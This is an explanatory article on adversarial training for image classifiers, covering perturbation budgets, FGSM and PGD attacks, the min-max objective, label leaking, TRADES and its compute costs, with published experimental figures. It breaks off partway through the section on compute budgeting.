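# Adversarial training with gradient-based pixel perturbations: its cost, the model access it needs, and its limits when images are resized

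## Attacked images, gradients, frequency and resizing: the basics

Adversarial training makes image-recognition models harder to fool. The trainer slightly changes the pixels of a training image in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. The trainer repeats this throughout training because the most damaging changes shift as the model learns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counts the method among three classes of defence that have remained effective against stronger attacks, but warns that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

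People often claim that adversarial training protects mainly against fine-grained noise and that resizing an image undoes the protection. Whether either claim is true depends on how gradient-based perturbations change pixels and how resizing then alters those pixels.

### Pixels, loss and gradients

A computer represents an image as a grid of numbers. Each pixel in a colour image has three numbers, for red, green and blue, which ordinary files store as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Machine-learning software usually divides them by 255, so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Images in CIFAR-10, a research collection of photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. Models usually take images from ImageNet, a larger benchmark with 1,000 classes, at 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers each.

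A classifier turns those numbers into a probability for each class. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the result is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

Training holds the image fixed and lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, the millions of internal numbers that determine its output. To find which way to adjust them, backpropagation works back from the loss through the layers, applying the chain rule of calculus at each one, and calculates the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Carrying the same calculation one step further back, to the input, gives the derivative with respect to every pixel value, which is called the input gradient. A positive entry means that brightening that pixel raises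 the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the input gradient to change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why a change too faint to see can matter. Such a model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every shift increases the total. The total rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image and an ε of 8/255, that is about 96 times the average size of a weight, though each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Neural networks are not linear, but the paper argues that designers build them to behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, and that this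 makes them vulnerable in the same way.

### The attacker and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The change itself is the perturbation, and "slightly" needs a number. That number is the perturbation budget, ε, and it means nothing until one also says how to measure the change. Two measures dominate:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a pixel value of 100 in the file may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and every value in the image may move that far at once.
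- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance: square all the changes, add them, take the square root. An ℓ2 budget of 1 could go entirely on turning one value from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ budget above forbids.

The ℓ2 length also depends on image size. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 12 for a 224 by 224 pixel image. The standard benchmark for CIFAR-10 is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, which *Auto-ART* (2026) traces to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). For ImageNet, researchers often use 4/255.

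The budget is one part of a threat model, which describes the attackers a defence is meant to stop. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that a threat model should cover the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the standard setting, the attacker's goal is any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. The attacker may alter the image within the budget, but not the weights or the training data. The standard setting also assumes that the attacker changes the exact numbers that enter the model, though papers often leave this unstated. Someone who uploads a photograph to a website has less control over those numbers, because the site's software may resize the photograph first.

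How much the attacker knows about the model makes a large difference. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute input gradients himself. With black-box access, he can only submit images and see the output, which may be the full set of probabilities or just the winning label. NIST uses the term gray-box for cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

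A black-box attacker, who cannot compute the target model's gradients directly, can train or download a similar model, called a surrogate, compute gradients through that, and try the resulting images on the target. If the images fool the target too, the perturbation has transferred. This works less reliably than a direct attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under black-box and transfer attacks. A defender should quote the white-box number because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, robustness to an attacker who knows everything about the model implies robustness to one who knows less, but not the reverse.

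These budgets are a simplification, and the same guide calls them "highly limited" as a description of real threats. NIST describes a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using gradients, and masking alone exceeds any small ℓ∞ budget. The argument for small budgets is that they are precise enough to test, and that a model that fails against a tiny perturbation will almost certainly fail against a cruder attack.

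### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker has made the most damaging change to each image that the budget allows. Nobody can compute that worst case exactly for a large network, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and report the share of images still classified correctly. This figure can overstate robust accuracy but not understate it, because a better attack might have succeeded where theirs failed.

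*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a paper from November 2026, lists publicly available ImageNet classifiers with their scores on 1,000 images at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which lets an attack change each pixel value by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255. One of the better ones, a network with 88 million weights, has an accuracy of 79.1% on unaltered images. Its accuracy is 55.6% under 100 steps of PGD, an attack that repeatedly follows the input gradient, and 53.1% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Although the model was built for robustness, its accuracy falls by 23.5 or 26 percentage points, depending on the attack.

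### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. A checkerboard with squares one pixel wide has high spatial frequency, because its brightness flips at every step, which is as fast as a pixel grid allows. On a plain wall lit from one side, the grey lightens so gradually that neighbouring pixels hardly differ, so the spatial frequency is low. Any image is a sum of patterns from across this range, with outlines and texture relying on the high frequencies and broad light and shade on the low ones.

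A perturbation, like an image, is a grid of numbers, so it has a spatial frequency. An attacker could add 8/255 to the white squares of an imaginary checkerboard and subtract 8/255 from the black ones, or add shading that changes gradually from −8/255 at one edge to +8/255 at the other. Both perturbations stay within the same ℓ∞ budget, because it limits how much each pixel changes but not how finely the changes vary across the image. The kinds of noise a model has learned to resist therefore have to be measured separately.

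### Why images get resized

Many networks take images of only one size. Inception v3, a widely used network, was trained on images of 299 by 299 pixels, and images of any other size must be resized to match. Researchers also shrink their training images to save computing time. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) reports that in most deployed pipelines, software resizes the image to the size the model needs, so the model never receives the pixels that the camera recorded.

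Software can compute the new grid, a step called resampling, in several ways:

- Nearest-neighbour copies one source pixel for each new pixel and ignores the rest.
- Bilinear takes a weighted average of nearby pixels. In a common version, which *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes, each new pixel draws on only four source pixels, however large the original.
- Area averaging, or the box filter, takes the mean of all the source pixels that the new pixel covers.

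Gentle shading comes through any of these more or less intact, but fine detail may not. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) explain in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* that software should blur an image before removing pixels to shrink it, and that greater shrinking requires more blur. Without enough blur, fine detail turns into false coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing.

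Resizing methods with the same name can also work differently in different libraries. When shrinking a picture of a circle to an eighth of its size, the Python imaging library Pillow widened its blur to match. OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch, with their default settings at the time, did not, and their results were jagged. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) describes a more extreme case, a specially made image of 6 by 6 pixels that nearest-neighbour resizing turned entirely black in Pillow and entirely white in OpenCV. The differences are much smaller for ordinary photographs, but anyone who tests a model still has to know which library prepared its images.

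Resizing can erase some differences between images entirely. Cakiroglu and colleagues built pairs of images with visibly different content, and different correct answers, that became bit-for-bit identical after resizing. Their method could produce such pairs for 17 of the 20 resize configurations they examined.

### How adversarial examples came to light

Attacks on simple classifiers are older than deep learning. In 2004, researchers showed how to slip messages past linear spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently made the surprising discovery that deep networks, which had just become very good at recognising images, could also be fooled by changes to an image that people could not see. The term "adversarial examples" comes from one of these groups.

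In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) treated the attack as an optimisation problem. They searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by its ℓ2 norm, that makes the network output a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. They solved this approximately with a standard gradient-based optimiser, and the attack succeeded on every image they tried. Their best-known illustration shows assorted photographs that AlexNet, the leading image network of the day, classified correctly at first but labelled "ostrich" after a barely visible change to each.

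They then compared these perturbations with random noise. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when the noise was strong enough to make them hardly readable (a standard deviation of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale). Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

The perturbations also transferred between networks. The team split the digit images into two halves, trained a network on each half, and made adversarial examples against the first network. With the perturbations scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1, these examples fooled the second network 43% of the time, though the two networks shared no training images. Random noise of equal strength fooled it 2.7% of the time. At their original, smaller size, the perturbations fooled it only 5.9% of the time, so transfer in this experiment required larger perturbations than the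 direct attack did.

### Why random noise was not enough

The cheap remedy would be to add random noise to the training images and let the model get used to it. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with a large ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, attacking each network with the one-step method they had just invented, FGSM:

| Training | Error under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Random +0.25 or −0.25 on each pixel | 86.2% |
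| Random amount between −0.25 and +0.25 on each pixel | 90.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 17.9% |

The linear model explains why training on random noise fails. Random shifts are as likely to raise the total as to lower it, so they mostly cancel, while the attacker's shifts all add up. With 3,072 inputs and weights of equal size, the attacker changes the total about 55 times as much as typical random noise does. Noisy training images therefore hardly ever contain shifts in the direction that would cause errors.

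Later measurements on photographs support this. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fooled a standard ImageNet network with gradient attacks on 94.2% of the images they tested. They then gave each vulnerable image 2,000 random perturbations, each ten times as long as the one that had fooled the network. At least one of the 2,000 changed the network's answer for only 2.5% of those images. Training CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images barely reduced their susceptibility to attack and lowered their accuracy considerably.

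Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report a more favorable result for noise in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They found that training with Gaussian noise "moderately improves" adversarial robustness, though less than adversarial training does. They argue that adversarial errors and errors under noise have the same source. If a linear model errs on 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, and those copies are typically at an ℓ2 distance of 5.54 from the original, then the nearest error is only 0.23 away. Moving that error further away requires making errors under noise even rarer.

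The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Sutton's group counted an image as vulnerable if a perturbation of any ℓ2 length up to 5 fooled the network. This test favors the attacker so heavily that a modest gain in robustness might not show up. Ford's group measured the distance to the nearest error, which does show a modest gain. Either way, a model learns slowly from noise because it already classifies nearly all of the noisy images correctly. Goodfellow and his co-authors described adversarial training as a search among those same noisy images for the few that the model gets wrong, and the input gradient makes that search practical.

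## Putting attacked images into the training loop

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done his worst to every image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

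Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, δ the perturbation and L the loss. E is the average over all images, in practice those in the training set. The inner part of the formula is a separate search for each image, with the weights fixed, for the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer part adjusts a single set of weights to reduce the average of those worst losses across all images.

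Min-max problems like this one go back to the work of the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. Adversarial training based on this problem is still the most widely used way to make a model robust, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

Adversarial training is appealing because a low worst-case loss guarantees robustness to the permitted perturbations. If an image's cross-entropy stays below 0.69 for all of them, the network always gives the correct class a probability above 50%, so no permitted attack can change its answer. However, the search used in training may miss the worst perturbation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the procedure as an approximation whose quality depends on the strength of the training attack.

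### Searching for the worst perturbation

The cheapest search pretends that the loss is a straight-line function of the pixels near the image. Changing pixel value i by δᵢ then changes the loss by gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is that pixel's entry in the input gradient. If no value may move by more than ε, the attacker gains most by moving every value the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

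x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image. The attack uses only the sign of this gradient for each pixel, so a pixel that hardly affects the loss changes by as much as one that affects it strongly.

The straight-line assumption breaks down if the gradient changes direction somewhere between the original image and the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent, PGD, deals with this by taking smaller steps and computing the gradient afresh at each one:

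xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α. The projection Π moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget this is simple: any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to exactly ε away. (The name says "descent" although the attacker climbs, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

Mądry's team tested how reliable this search is. For each of several images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the budget. The end points were about as far apart as randomly chosen points, yet their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. One run of PGD therefore finds a perturbation about as damaging as 100,000 runs do. The team conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that uses only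 gradients, but acknowledged that there might be isolated, much worse perturbations that gradient methods don't find.

### The loop, step by step

With PGD as the inner search, one round of training goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to every pixel value, and clip the results to the valid range from 0 to 1.
3. Run the network on these images and backpropagate the loss to the pixels, leaving the weights alone.
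4. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
5. Put any value that is now more than ε from the original image back to the edge of the budget.
6. Clip again to the range from 0 to 1, since an image file cannot hold anything darker than black or brighter than white.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the chosen number of steps is complete.
8. Run the network on the final images, with their original labels, and update the weights to lower the loss, exactly as in ordinary training.
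9. Discard the attacked images and go on to the next batch.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the attack has a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. The random start moves the pixel to 105. If the gradient is negative every time, the value falls to 103, 101, 99, 97, 95 and 93, and the seventh step would take it to 91. That is 9 below the original, so the projection raises it to 92.

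The trainer has to make new attacked images for every batch, and each extra step costs another pass through the network and back.

### A linear classifier by hand

A two-class linear classifier shows how the training loop affects the weights, because its inner search can be solved exactly. The true class y is +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b, where w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the prediction is correct. As in the linear model described earlier, the most damaging attack shifts each input xⱼ by ε, up or down depending on y and the sign of its weight wⱼ. This reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

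If a linear classifier has 1,000 weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, their absolute values add up to 10. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the attack lowers the margin by about 0.31. An image with a margin of 0.5 is still classified correctly, with a margin of 0.19, but an image with a margin of 0.2 ends at −0.11 and is misclassified. The margin falls less if some pixels are already black or white and cannot move further. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

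Logistic regression, the usual way to train such a classifier, has the loss ln(1 + e^(−margin)). Its adversarial version simply uses the reduced margin:

ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁))

For the image with a margin of 0.5, the attack raises this loss from 0.47 to 0.60. Differentiating the reduced margin with respect to one weight gives yxⱼ − ε·sign(wⱼ). The first term moves the weight in the direction that increases the unattacked image's margin, as in ordinary training. The second pulls the weight towards zero with a strength of ε. If a pixel's brightness agrees with the label by less than ε on average over the images that still contribute to the loss, the second term outweighs the first and the weight shrinks to zero. The classifier therefore relies on fewer pixels, those whose brightness agrees more strongly with the label.

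In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) liken the result to Lasso, a standard regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so sets many of them to zero. Goodfellow's team pointed out an important difference. The adversarial penalty is inside the loss, so it fades once the images have comfortable margins, while an ordinary penalty remains. They could train a network on MNIST with an adversarial budget of 0.25, but an ordinary penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 kept the error on the training images above 5%.

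FGSM is exact for a linear model, so PGD's additional steps would gain nothing. They are worth their cost only because deep networks bend.

### Updating the weights at the perturbation found

Step 8 of the loop computes the weight update as if the attacked image were fixed. This looks suspicious because the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so the attacker would choose a different one after the update.

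Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, is the usual justification for holding the perturbation fixed when computing the gradient. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and exactly one perturbation is the worst, the derivative of the worst-case loss equals the derivative of the ordinary loss with that perturbation held fixed. When the weights change slightly, the worst perturbation changes too, but updating it adds too little loss to affect the derivative, because the old perturbation was already at the maximum.

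This holds for the linear classifier, where the attacked input is xⱼ − yε·sign(wⱼ). If we treat that input as fixed and differentiate the margin with respect to wⱼ, we get yxⱼ − ε·sign(wⱼ), the same expression as before.

Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Most contain ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and so put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. PGD also stops at a local maximum rather than the true one, so *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says the theorem "does not strictly apply". Mądry and colleagues respond that the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to the region around the local maximum. This is reasonable if the search was good, but after a poor search the update can point in a misleading direction, according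 to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). In practice, trainers usually stop the search early.

The condition that there be a single worst perturbation causes the real trouble. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that the update lowers the worst-case loss even when several perturbations tie for worst. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showing that the update can raise the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. Cevher, one of those colleagues, illustrates the problem in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* with a model that has one weight, θ. The attacker picks a δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|, which is lowest at θ = 0. At that point every δ gives the same loss, so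 they all tie. If the search returns δ = 1, the trainer treats the loss as θ, which has a slope of 1, and lowers the weight. This raises the worst-case loss, which was already at its minimum.

The original proof by Mądry and colleagues contains a mistake. They showed that the worst-case loss rises if the weights move along the gradient, and concluded that it falls if the weights move the opposite way. That holds for a smooth function, but at the bottom of a V the loss rises in both directions. The linear classifier has such a point wherever a weight is exactly zero, because changing that input then has no effect. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) follows the software library PyTorch in treating the sign of zero as zero. The ε term then drops out of the update for that weight, leaving only the yxⱼ term.

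Near-ties seem to be common in deep networks, though exact ties are probably rare. The 100,000 PGD runs ended in different places with almost equal losses, and Cevher shows the same pattern. A weight update of realistic size can therefore lower the loss at the perturbation the search found while raising it at another that was nearly as bad. To address this, Latorre and colleagues proposed collecting several perturbations for each image and choosing an update that works against all of them. On CIFAR-10, their method gained robustness faster early in training and trained more stably. The standard method still did better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, a rescaling of signals between layers that many image networks use. The team wrote that current theory cannot explain why.

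The case for the usual update is mostly empirical. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily, but this is not guaranteed, even for linear models. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that attacker and classifier may never converge if they take turns making the best possible reply to each other. Feng and Paudice studied the more usual gradient updates with a constant step size. They found data sets on which the worst-case loss keeps rising again from time to time, forever, so a jump in the loss does not by itself mean the code is wrong. If a linear classifier can separate the attacked data, the direction of the weights still converges to the one with the largest worst-case margin.

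### The 2017 experiments on digits and photographs

Mądry and colleagues first tried the loop on MNIST, using a small network with two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, a large amount, and took 40 steps of 0.01 during training. With ordinary training, the network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly but only 6.4% under FGSM. With adversarial training, it classified 98.8% correctly on clean digits, 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD. The strongest attack, 100 steps from 20 random starts, reduced accuracy to 89.3%.

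These scores are less impressive than they look, because the digits are almost purely black and white. The team found that the trained network used only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters, and that each of the three just compared pixels with a threshold. Anything that an attacker adds to a dark pixel disappears if the pixel stays below the threshold. This defense doesn't carry over to photographs, which have many middle tones. Even on digits, thresholds alone were not enough. When the team built them into networks by hand and trained those networks in the ordinary way, PGD fooled them on every test image.

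For the photographs of CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8/255, and the training attack took seven steps of 2/255. They trained a residual network, a common design for image recognition, and a version ten times as wide. The wide one gave these accuracies:

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Attacked with FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
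| Attacked with PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised a network's accuracy under attack from almost zero to nearly 50%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by about 8 percentage points. The team called the result "still far from satisfactory". Increasing the attack from 7 steps to 20 reduced the trained network's accuracy by 4 points, so defenders should test with more steps than they used in training.

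Network size also mattered. After PGD training, the narrow network reached only 79.4% on clean images and 43.7% under 20 steps of PGD, so the extra width raised clean accuracy far more than robustness. On MNIST, ordinary training worked on the smallest networks, but PGD training left them giving the same answer for every digit. Mądry and colleagues explain that a robust boundary between two classes has to separate the whole boxes of permitted perturbations around the images, not just the images themselves, and that this can require a much more complicated shape.

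### Label leaking

The middle row of the table looks like an error because the network trained on FGSM images recognises FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones, yet misclassifies every image attacked with PGD.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had found the same effect on ImageNet and named it label leaking. FGSM changes every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down, and the pattern of ups and downs depends on the correct label, because the attacker needs that label to compute the loss. If the pattern is regular enough, the network can learn to infer the label from it without recognising the object. The loss on attacked images then falls during training, which looks like success, but the network has learned to rely on a pattern that no sensible attacker would include.

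The transfer results of Mądry and colleagues support this account. They made FGSM images using one FGSM-trained network and tested another on them, trained separately from different initial weights. A wide network classified 92.2% of these images correctly when they came from another wide network and 93.6% when they came from a narrow one, again more than its 90.3% on clean images. Its own gradients were not used to make the images, so the helpful information must have been in the perturbations. Its accuracy was only between 54% and 65% on FGSM images from ordinarily trained networks.

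Kurakin's team reported that label leaking disappears if the attack does not use the correct label. The attack can instead use the network's own top prediction, or step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) contradicts this, reporting leaking even when the attack did not use the true labels. The paper's explanation is that one-step training bends the loss around each image until a step along the gradient lowers it. Use of the correct label and this bending may both contribute to leaking. Either way, the problem comes from training on a single, predictable step.

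One-step training left networks vulnerable to many-step attacks even when it avoided the leak. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network with steps towards the least likely class. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 74.5% under the one-step attack used in training, close to its 77.6% on clean images. Under a many-step version of the same attack, its accuracy was 3.0%, barely above the 1.8% of an ordinary network. They also tried training on many-step attacks but saw no benefit, and suspected that this approach might need much larger networks. The PGD results on CIFAR-10, which has far smaller images, came a year later.

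One-step training is still useful when the perturbation budget is small, because the loss is then nearly linear and FGSM finds almost the same perturbations as PGD. It also needs much less compute, so researchers keep trying to repair it and to prevent its other known failure, catastrophic overfitting, which is a sudden collapse in mid-training.

### Budget, steps and the share of clean images

The perturbation budget, ε, should come from the threat model but stay below 0.5 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. At 0.5 or more, an attacker can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier could recognise. Mądry's networks were at least as accurate under attacks smaller than their training budget as under attacks that used all of it, but on MNIST accuracy dropped sharply soon after attacks exceeded it. A trainer who is unsure should therefore choose a larger budget, as long as the loss of clean accuracy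 is acceptable.

Kurakin and colleagues found instead that networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that exact value. They recommend drawing a new ε for every image, and drew theirs from between 0 and 16 levels out of 255, with small values more likely. The difference in findings probably comes from the attacks used. A one-step attack always moves the pixels by the full ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes, while PGD with a random start can leave a pixel anywhere within the budget.

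The right step size depends on the number of steps. Seven steps of 2/255 cover 14/255, enough to take a pixel from almost anywhere within a budget of 8/255 to either edge. The attack stops short of the edge if the steps are too small, and jumps from one edge to the other if they are too large, which brings back the problem with FGSM. A quarter of the budget per step is still a common choice. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes tests that use this step size with 20 steps and three random starts. Training needs only one start per image, because the image gets a new one each time it is used. More steps make the search more thorough, but the loss levels off after a few.

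Another choice is whether to keep some clean images in the batch. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and attacked versions of each image equal weight. Kurakin and colleagues attacked 16 of the 32 images in each batch and multiplied the loss on those by 0.3, so attacked images made up less than a quarter of the total weight. Their network lost only 0.8 percentage points of clean accuracy. They also found that networks with batch normalisation needed both kinds of image in the same batch. Mądry and colleagues attacked every image. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that FGSM training typically replaces half of the images with attacked ones, while PGD training typically replaces all of them.

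The argument for attacking every training image is that the min-max objective has no separate term for clean images and doesn't need one. The clean image is within the perturbation budget, so its loss can never exceed the worst-case loss, and lowering the worst-case loss also limits the clean loss. The argument for mixing clean and attacked images is that most images a deployed model receives come from people who are not attacking it. The small loss of accuracy in Kurakin's network is weak evidence for mixing, because the network did not resist many-step attacks.

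The loss that the attacker maximises is also open to question, because the defender cares about wrong answers and cross-entropy is only a proxy for them. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) criticise the standard formulation for giving both sides the same loss. Low enough cross-entropy guarantees a correct answer, but an attacker can raise it without causing an error. Suppose the correct answer is "cat", and one perturbation makes the network output 40% cat, 30% dog and 30% fox, while another makes it output 45% cat, 50% dog and 5% fox. Cross-entropy is 0.92 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so PGD would choose the first, although only the second causes an error. Robey, Latorre and colleagues instead search separately for each wrong class, pushing its score as far as possible above that of the correct class, and train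 on the most successful result. With ten classes, this takes nine searches per image. Cevher's slides show that this method also prevented robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images declines late in training.

### TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, the best-known alternative to training on attacked images alone. It splits the errors a model makes under attack into two groups: images the model already gets wrong when clean, and images it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary to another class. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other, as a made-up example shows. Each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that is perfect on clean inputs gets every input wrong under attack, because an attacker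 can push each one into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

TRADES therefore has one term for each group of errors:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two such lists are. The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The right-hand term is large if some permitted perturbation can change the network's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. It does not involve the label, so a trainer can also apply it to unlabelled images. The number β sets how much robustness counts against accuracy. (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ.)

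The loop has to be changed slightly so that PGD starts from the clean image plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. On the clean image itself, the two lists are identical, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero, and PGD would have no direction to follow.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network of moderate size on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, practically 8/255, and measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD:

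| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β increases in TRADES, each additional point of robust accuracy requires a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and loses about 4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds 1 point and loses 2. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% on clean images and 56.6% under attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% and 47.0% in the same comparison. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries, in which attackers could see only the label each model returned.

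A low β carries a risk that these figures do not show. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, changing only the random seed between runs. A normal run scored 24.4% under 10 steps of PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another run scored 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Most of the extra loss in accuracy came from an attack that does not use gradients. This is a sign of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to PGD without the network becoming robust.

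With β = 1, all ten runs failed at every batch size and learning rate tested. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten failed with batches of 128 images, seven with batches of 256 and none with batches of 512. With β = 6, no more than one run in ten failed at any setting. The problem is less common with ten classes than with a hundred, so Zhang's results for low β may well be sound, but PGD scores alone cannot show whether they are. Someone who trains several TRADES networks and keeps the one with the highest PGD score may be choosing one that failed.

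## Budgeting for compute and lost accuracy

Before starting, a trainer can estimate both costs of adversarial training: the extra computation and the loss of clean accuracy.

### The K+1 rule

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does each attack step. If the attack takes K steps, each training step needs K pairs of passes to build the perturbation and one more pair to update the weights. Adversarial training therefore takes about K+1 times as much compute as ordinary training for the same number of epochs (runs through the training set). That is 8 times as much with the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and 11 times as much with ten steps, which is now common.

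Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) count compute the same way in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They treat 50 epochs of two-step training as equal to 75 epochs of one-step training or 37.5 epochs of three-step training. Multiplying the epochs by K+1 gives 150 pairs of passes per image in each case (50 × 3, 75 × 2 and 37.5 × 4).

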